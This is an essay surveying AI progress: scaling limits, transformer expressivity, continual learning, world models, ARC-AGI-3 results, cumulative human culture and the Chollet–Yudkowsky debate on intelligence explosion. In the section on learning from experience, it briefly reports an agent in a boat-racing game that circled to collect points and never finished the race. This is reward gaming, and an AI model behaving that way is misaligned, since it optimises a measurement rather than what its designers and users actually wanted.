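A long chain of reasoning can do better than separate attempts because the model can build on partial results and correct its mistakes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, with the acceleration starting around the time reasoning models arrived. How much of this came from longer reasoning is unclear, since companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration in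 an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may suggest that extra computation drove much of the progress elsewhere, but companies may also have neglected this type of task in training.

### Search and the bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that general methods that could use more computation repeatedly overtook programs built on human knowledge. Chess programs with deep search beat programs built around human ideas of strategy, and general methods also won in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an example of the older approach from the 1970s, when researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial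 infections and wrote hundreds of if-then rules from the answers. The rules left out any expertise the doctors could not put into words.

Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Some people go further and regard intelligence as essentially search, a process of generating possibilities, testing them and keeping the best. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, is a pure version of this idea because it considers every environment that a program could describe.

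Search alone fails because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A proof of 100 symbols, each from an alphabet of 30, is one of about 10¹⁴⁸ possible strings. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second for the age of the universe would get through about 10³⁶. But a system with good prior assumptions that gave the right next symbol a 90% probability each time would write the whole proof correctly about once in 38,000 attempts. Wolpert and Macready proved a more general result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well, so a method can beat blind guessing only if its assumptions suit the problems it faces.

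Pretraining supplies such assumptions, and small differences in loss matter greatly over long answers. A model's probability of producing a given passage of 100 tokens is roughly *e* to the power of −100 times its loss per token. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 therefore makes a typical passage about 10 billion times as likely. The practical gain is smaller because a program or proof can be written correctly in many ways, but a better predictor still greatly reduces the amount of search needed.

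This is a good objection to the view that intelligence is only search. It leaves most of Sutton's argument intact, because he included learning, and a system can learn its assumptions from data. The remaining dispute is over how much a designer has to build in for learning to be efficient. A person can pass a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, or over 6 million hours at 30 miles an hour. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, since a learner driver also brings years of seeing and moving, and whatever evolution built into the brain.

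Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, concludes that scaling language models will not be enough for human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research" with much bigger computers. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Even if scaling keeps working, it could still be a very expensive way to learn, and the expense will matter more as training runs grow.

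### When money, chips or energy would run short

Money is probably the first limit. If a company spent $100 billion on AI hardware in one year and multiplied that by 2.5 each year, it would be spending about $1.6 trillion three years later and nearly $10 trillion after five. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. Spending can therefore keep growing at its recent pace into the 2030s only if AI brings in trillions of dollars in revenue. Otherwise, growth will have to slow around the end of this decade.

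Electricity would become a problem at about the same time or a little later. If the largest training project used one gigawatt and its demand doubled every year, it would need 32 gigawatts after five years and more than the United States now uses on average after nine. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit and chip production next. Chip supply responds slowly to demand because factories take years to build and manufacturers must also expand production of specialised memory and packaging. These estimates predate the growth of 2025 and 2026, so the actual dates could be earlier or later.

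Genewein and colleagues think the trend could plausibly continue until at least the end of the decade, increasing effective compute another thousandfold. They consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but continue. If hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.05, that would remove about 7% of the reducible error each year instead of 11%, and halving the error would take about nine years instead of six. Progress would slow further if better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs, as some seem to.

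## What new architectures are meant to add

More computing power and data improve today's models, but some researchers doubt that models of this kind can ever reason far better than people. They want to change the architecture, the network's basic plan. Almost every language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token, a step called attention, and then processes the result with a small network. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and runs the whole stack again. Its parameters, or weights, stay the same while people use it.

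### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The fixed number of layers limits how much a transformer can work out before it produces its next token. Suppose five coloured cups are in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth". A person would update the order after each swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps in sequence. A network can save time by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But with this method, a long enough list still needs more rounds than the fixed layers can perform.

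Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if a transformer's internal numbers have limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass falls within a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially (like *n*² or *n*³ for an input of length *n*). A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. They can also solve the cup game with four cups, but complexity theorists widely believe that they cannot solve it with five cups for lists of every length.

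Beliefs of this sort have become a little less certain. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of a famous one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among the AI results of 2026. The limit is also mild for many practical purposes, since a model with 100 layers can fit 20 rounds of combining swaps if training happens to find that method.

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the limit. The model writes down the arrangement after the first swap, reads its own text, applies the second swap and continues, so each pass does only one easy step. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layers in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what different amounts of writing add, for transformers with a small change to the standard design.

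| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | Also anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide in one reading of the input, including the cup game |
| Polynomial in *n* | Every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The theorem is therefore a poor argument against reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. It also doesn't show that a trained model will be able to do everything that is possible with some choice of weights, because training may never find those weights.

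Writing is also slow, and it forces every intermediate result into words. Some researchers instead run the same layers many times before the network answers. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer this way. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than many large language models of the time. However, it could only solve puzzles of the kind it had trained on. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that the main versions of a rival design, state-space models, have the same single-pass limit as transformers, even though they carry a running summary of the text and so look well suited to the cup game.

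### Learning that continues after training

A new employee knows the job much better after six months, but a language model with frozen weights starts every conversation with the same knowledge unless someone gives it a record of earlier ones. Sutskever regards this as a central shortcoming. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described his aim as something like a very bright teenager who is eager to learn each job, rather than a system that already knows them all.

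The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what happens to it. The trouble is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes weights that old skills depend on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) proposed a partial solution in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. Their method adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

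θᵢ is one weight, θᵢ with the label "old" is its value after the earlier task, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the earlier task depends on it. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. If λ is 2, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total when *F* is 10, but only 0.0001 when *F* is 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that matter little to the old task. The method let one network learn several Atari games in turn, though it played them less well than separate networks did. A network that learns for years would also gradually run out of weights it could change without harming old skills.

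In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues at Google left the main network unchanged and attached a small memory network whose weights change as it reads. The memory predicts what should go with each new piece of text. When the text is surprising, the prediction error is large and the memory changes more. Older contents slowly fade. The design could find single facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens. But the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and retrieving a fact is much easier than learning a trade.

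A form of memory that takes less compute leaves the weights unchanged and stores what the model learns as text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell the record held at most about 42 past screens. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

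Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, went further with an open model on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code to files they can read later. They scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, and nobody trained any weights on the test games.

So a system with frozen weights can learn something new by keeping notes, at least over a period of hours. It is much less clear that notes would be enough for a whole career. They suit knowledge that can be put into words or code, such as the rules of a game. A surgeon's feel for tissue or an editor's sense of how a sentence sounds may require changes to the weights, and after a few years the notes would be too long to read before each task.

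### Predicting abstract states

LeCun's main complaint is about what models learn to predict. A language model predicts the next token, and many video models predict every pixel of the next frame. In a film of a tree on a windy day, most of the pixels belong to leaves whose movements nobody can predict and nobody needs to. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it sees into an abstract description and predicts only the next description. A simple version of its training error is

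$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E'(y) \rVert$$

where *x* is the present scene, *a* is an action and *y* is the scene that follows. *E* is an encoder, a network that turns a scene into a list of numbers, and *P* predicts the next list from the present one. The bars stand for the distance between prediction and result. Since no pixels appear in the formula, the encoder is free to ignore the leaves.

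The encoder could also discard all information by giving every scene the same numbers. The predictions would then be perfect but useless, a failure known as collapse. A common way to prevent this is to make *E′* a slowly changing average of past versions of *E* instead of training it directly.

To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to it. It performs the first action, observes the result and plans again. Assran and colleagues at Meta tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. A robot arm using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories not included in its training data. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that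 generated full video frames.

This is decent evidence that abstract prediction is an efficient way to learn about physical movement. According to the AI news site Transformer, LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models that could also simulate cause and effect outside the physical world, for instance when a business breaks the goal of entering a new market into smaller steps. Success at picking up a cup does not show that the method will work for that kind of problem.

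Rival world models predict what things look like. Google's Genie 3 produces realistic scenes that an agent can walk around in for a few minutes, but World Labs, which builds a similar system, concedes that such models generate "what a viewer would see, not what is". Another obstacle is that first-person video of ordinary tasks is scarce, so some start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook and do laundry.

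Language models may already build world models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They found the state of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they edited that activity, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. But the transformer in Vafa and colleagues' *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York even though the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. Training a model to predict can produce a good world model, but high accuracy on familiar routes doesn't guarantee one.

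### Learning from experience alone

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton object to training on human data because the system inherits human assumptions. A system trained on the writing of 300 years ago might explain everything with Newton's mechanics. It would learn a better theory only by acting in the world and seeing its predictions fail.

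Their alternative is reinforcement learning from the start, with no human examples to imitate. One basic method, temporal difference learning, lets a system improve its forecasts before it knows the final outcome:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr]$$

*V*(*s*) is the forecast in situation *s*, *r* is what happens on the way to the next situation *s′*, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much the future counts. Suppose a driver expects to be home in 30 minutes, but hits a traffic jam after 10 and now expects the rest of the trip to take 35. With γ at 1, the first forecast was 10 + 35 − 30 = 15 minutes too low. At a learning rate of 0.1, the driver corrects for a tenth of that error while still in traffic, and would expect 31.5 minutes next time. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics in the 1980s, before neuroscientists found that the brain's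 dopamine system appears to use much the same rule.

Silver left Google DeepMind in 2026 and raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company built on this idea. The company has no product yet, so the case for the idea still depends mainly on games. Real tasks can be much harder to learn this way. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, with five options each time, a beginner acting at random succeeds about once in 95 trillion attempts and has almost nothing to learn from until then. People avoid this problem partly through instruction and imitation, which the approach gives up.

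Someone also has to define success. Sutton and Silver suggest using measurements from the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system or heart rate for a health adviser. But a system may improve the measurement without doing what its designers wanted. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks models trained on human text are easier to make safe because they start with a rough version of ordinary human values. He told Transformer that the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising them first.

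### Joining language models to symbolic procedures

A symbolic procedure works with explicit statements and exact rules, as algebra does. Its steps are easy to check, but its rules don't determine which step to try next. Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths, and neurosymbolic systems are designed to combine the two.

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, shows how well combining a language model with a symbolic program can work in a narrow field. Many geometry proofs become easy once someone adds the right extra point or line to the diagram. In *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024), Trinh and colleagues used a language model to suggest these additions and a symbolic program to deduce everything that followed. The symbolic program solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems alone and 25 with the language model's help, about as many as an average gold medallist.

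Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, wants to apply the idea to discovery in general. Cao compares a language model to a net that has holes however finely developers weave it. In Cao's view, people keep revising their linked concepts and can add new ones, while a trained model only recombines what its fixed weights contain. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with symbolic structures that can change after training.

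The system's best-known demonstration is weak. Asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, it suggested layered scales like those of a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer put the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. Cao may be right that existing models can't reach some ideas, but they could have produced this one.

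Purely symbolic systems remain far behind the leading systems on general puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes one that uses no neural network and looks for the shortest program that explains each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 contest's winning neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

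Many of the strongest systems are neurosymbolic in a looser sense, because the language model writes the symbolic part itself. Frieder's agents solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by writing small programs and testing them on the examples. Designers do not have to build a separate reasoning engine if the model can write one as needed. This is a success for the symbolic tradition, but it makes replacements for language models harder to sell.

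### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of fixed limits

ARC-AGI-3 was a good test of several of these claims, because its designers built it around things that language models did badly. An agent sees a grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the aim, so it has to explore, form a theory of the game and make a plan. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the median. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary performance.

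At the start of the year, sceptics seemed to have good grounds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, said that AI reasoning was still limited to areas covered by its training. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that humans' way of learning from a few examples was "orders of magnitude better" than AI's. The scores below are for the test's hidden games.

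| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers but rejects software built for the test. The adapted scores are fair by that rule.

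ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, its score ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. Much of its apparent inability to learn was therefore caused by a failure to remember.

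Astra's notes show that it invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to track the state of the game and plan ahead. For example, "retract10 to2" meant pulling in one coloured mechanism to a length of 2. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure neural networks, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

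These results refute the claims that a system with frozen weights cannot work out unfamiliar rules and that AI always needs far more tries than a person. They are weaker evidence that the transformer needs no replacement, because outsiders know little about how Astra works, and OpenAI might have changed the architecture. Older models provide better evidence on that point. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan inside it. With their weights unchanged, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. People supplied the method, which Chollet's rule forbids, but the models could evidently carry it out months before the standard scores showed it.

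The games are small and deterministic, with a definite end, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as human-level AI. Developers can also train on similar games, since 25 are public. A model that needs few actions may still need a lot of computation. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted. Outside the test, Mowshowitz found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but is often bad at working out what its user wanted.

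### Whether scaling needs help

LeCun has given two main reasons for thinking that language models will fall short. The first is that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, a 10,000-token answer is right about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that models can't recover from mistakes. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and the long proofs of 2026 would have been almost impossible without that ability.

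The second reason is that text carries too little information about the world. LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at 2 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and so has taken in about 115 trillion bytes by sight, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. This is a stronger argument, especially for robots. But most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment before, and people blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, so the number of bytes cannot be what matters most.

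Sutskever doubts how well models generalise. In the same 2025 interview, he imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that models are like the first. He expects scaling to keep improving models but still leave something important missing. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against his view, since the games were new to the models, while Mowshowitz's complaint about Astra supports it.

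Hassabis thinks existing techniques might reach human-level AI with some innovation, and puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%. Other researchers were more sceptical when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). In that survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level AI, and over 60% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The survey came before every result in the table above. It also left respondents to decide what counts as a current approach, and they could disagree about whether a language model that writes and runs its own programs is one.

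Given that ambiguity, present systems will probably absorb the missing parts one at a time. Genewein and colleagues note that most gains in algorithmic efficiency since the transformer have come from many small changes. The recent additions of long reasoning, saved notes and self-written code fit the same pattern. Companies are also looking for larger changes. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

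Language models might also find the missing ideas themselves. Marblestone points out that a model good enough to do research could invent a way to keep learning after training, even if scaling never produced that ability directly. He doubts this will happen soon because he expects models to struggle to move beyond the framework they were trained in. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

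## How human ability grew through groups and culture

New architectures and larger training runs can improve a single AI system, but better brains explain little of what people have gained in the last 50,000 years. An engineer can now calculate whether a bridge will hold, and a nurse can cure infections that used to kill, with much the same brain as a hunter-gatherer. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with tools and other aids. Techne has grown enormously while human intelligence has changed little.

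The usual explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns knowledge and techniques from the last and adds to them. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, compares the process to a ratchet because people fix flaws in the designs they inherit and pass on the improved versions. A ten-year-old can multiply 347 by 86 on paper thanks to a notation that mathematicians in India developed over centuries. The child doesn't need to know why the method works or be cleverer than an educated Roman, who lacked that notation.

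### What makes culture accumulate

Culture accumulates only if people copy it faithfully. If each generation passes on 95% of what it knows about a craft and nobody rediscovers the rest, only 13% is left after 40 generations, or about a thousand years. If each passes on 99.9%, 96% is left. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* found a similar threshold in a simulation of evolving populations. When learning from others was already common, both it and large brains persisted under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85% accurate. When most individuals started out learning alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be almost perfect. This may be why cumulative culture is rare among animals.

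Copying only preserves what people already know. Improvements come from experiments, lucky mistakes and combinations of existing ideas, and specialisation gives some people time to look for them. As Genewein and colleagues point out, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather his own food, even with every relevant book available. Writing lets people learn from someone they never met, and a text doesn't fade as a memory does. Institutions also help. Schools, for example, train newcomers, and scientific journals have specialists check a claim before others build on it.

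### Young children and apes

If culture explains most of the difference between people and other apes, young children should be unusually good at learning from others before they are unusually good at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young for school or writing. Each took the same 16 kinds of test over a total of three to five hours. Some tested physical reasoning, such as keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. Others tested social skills, such as copying a demonstrated solution and working out what someone was trying to do.

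| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests, correct answers | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests, correct answers | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tests and were better at using a stick to reach a reward. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of test.

The result is good evidence that children have an early advantage in learning from others. It is weaker evidence against a human advantage in general intelligence, because the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Humans could develop an advantage in physical reasoning later, with or without schooling. The social tests may also have favoured the children, because the experimenters were human and the children had already been talking for about a year.

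### Tasmania's lost tools

If culture depends on copying, a group that becomes too small might lose skills. The best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference seems to come from tools that Tasmanians once had and lost. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared from the record. Fish bones also disappeared about 3,800 years ago.

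The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of these. The average change in skill per generation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how much learners vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. Suppose β is 1. A simple skill with an α of 5 improves in any group of at least 84 people, while a harder one with an α of 8 needs about 1,670. If the group shrinks from 4,000 people to 800, the simple skill goes on improving and the harder one slowly declines.

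Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best expert. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappeared when everyone copied a parent or the majority. They also point out that a shrinking group can practise more, and that a group that catches fewer fish with its nets might trade for food instead of giving up nets.

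Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If only a fraction *p* of learning is from the best expert, the change in skill is *p* times as large, but the group size that separates gain from loss stays the same. Group size stops affecting the change in skill only when *p* is zero, and they cite evidence that people in small societies do learn from outsiders who are more skilled than their parents. This answers the objection about parents well, but it doesn't settle what happened in Tasmania.

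The archaeology is disputed too. Some of the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that found no overall decline, because Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) concludes that there is no satisfying explanation of complex culture yet. Henrich and his co-authors now call Tasmania one case among many and say that little of their argument depends on it.

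Comparisons between societies are also mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. For hunter-gatherers, however, *Expanding the causal menu* describes several surveys in which the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. It also cites a count in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support an effect of population size. Henrich's side replies that these tests used census figures, when the number that matters is how many people exchange knowledge. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has a good count of who learned from whom in the distant past.

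### Experiments on group size

Laboratory studies can control who learns from whom. *United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) reports two experiments in which larger groups were better at maintaining complex skills. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes the first, in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game 15 times. In the second, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to edit an image or tie knots from either one or five members of the previous "generation".

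Fay and colleagues got the opposite result with 543 students who made paper planes. In the groups, each student studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then made one. Over eight generations, flight distance grew by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane and by only 0.22 metres when they saw two, and it fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four. The larger groups produced better planes to copy in the first generation, but students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, possibly because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

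The main difference may be that students in the earlier experiments knew the scores and could choose to study just the best example, while the plane makers had to look at everything. More people produce more good ideas, but a group benefits only if its members can find the good ones and copy them accurately. In real societies, reputations, prices and school curricula help people find good ideas.

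### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich use the term "collective brain" for a society whose members learn from one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that innovations emerge from the whole network and don't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. How well the network works depends on how much people interact, how accurately they copy and how varied their ideas are. Most people only partly understand the things they use, but they can still improve them by keeping changes that work. Larger advances usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas.

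*Animal and human innovation*, a review of research on problem-solving, calls this a strong claim because it makes social learning the cause of human inventiveness and rejects the view that innovations need unusually inventive people. The example of Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace supports the claim. They arrived at natural selection separately, after both travelled widely and read the same essay on population by Thomas Malthus. If Darwin had died young, biologists would probably still have had the idea at about the same time.

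But the claim goes too far if it means that individual ability hardly matters. Millions of people had access to the same books as Darwin and Wallace, and very few thought of natural selection. The collective brain explains why certain discoveries become possible at certain times, but who makes them and how soon could still depend a good deal on individual ability.

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

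François Chollet, who later devised the ARC tests, used this kind of evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion in AI. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

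Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All intelligence is specialised. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
2. A brain needs a culture to develop. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire normal human abilities.
3. If the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power and solve the great open problems. Mostly they don't.
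4. People's ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing AI, therefore lies mainly in shared tools and knowledge such as books, mathematics and the internet.
5. No human being could build a greater intelligence alone, and no single AI could either. Civilisation as a whole will go on improving AI, at about the steady pace at which it has improved everything else.

Yudkowsky accepts that no mind works equally well in every possible world, but argues that minds can still be more or less general in the actual one. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

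$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of heads of 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than a fixed guess of 73%. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule stays near 50% forever, but a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. People are therefore more general than the rule, and something else could be more general still.

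Yudkowsky replies to the third step by arguing that people are all very similar. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so the achievements of the cleverest people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. By the same reasoning, someone who had met only chimpanzees could conclude that no ape would ever reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also doubts that the wild children show how much knowledge is stored in culture. Other people were always present during human evolution, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them.

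Yudkowsky disputes the claim that no single system can surpass a civilisation. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which went beyond everything people had learned about Go in three days of playing against itself. He also cites Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four strong players.

These two examples are weaker than his general argument. Most of science has nothing like Go's fixed rules and clear winner. Kasparov's win shows that an online crowd is a poor way to combine minds. It doesn't show that one mind can do without a culture, because Kasparov had learned from generations of chess players.

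Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how fast civilisation improves. Chollet wrote that progress in science is "measurably linear", since physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science and blames its linear progress on human bureaucracies, but points out that the world economy has grown exponentially.

Chollet is right about where most human ability comes from, but his conclusion doesn't follow. The more of that ability lies outside the brain, in books and tools, the more of it a machine can acquire without being human. AI systems have since acquired much of it through pretraining. The systems that solved long-standing mathematical problems in 2026 relied heavily on human mathematics, as Chollet would expect, but they went further than the people who had produced it.

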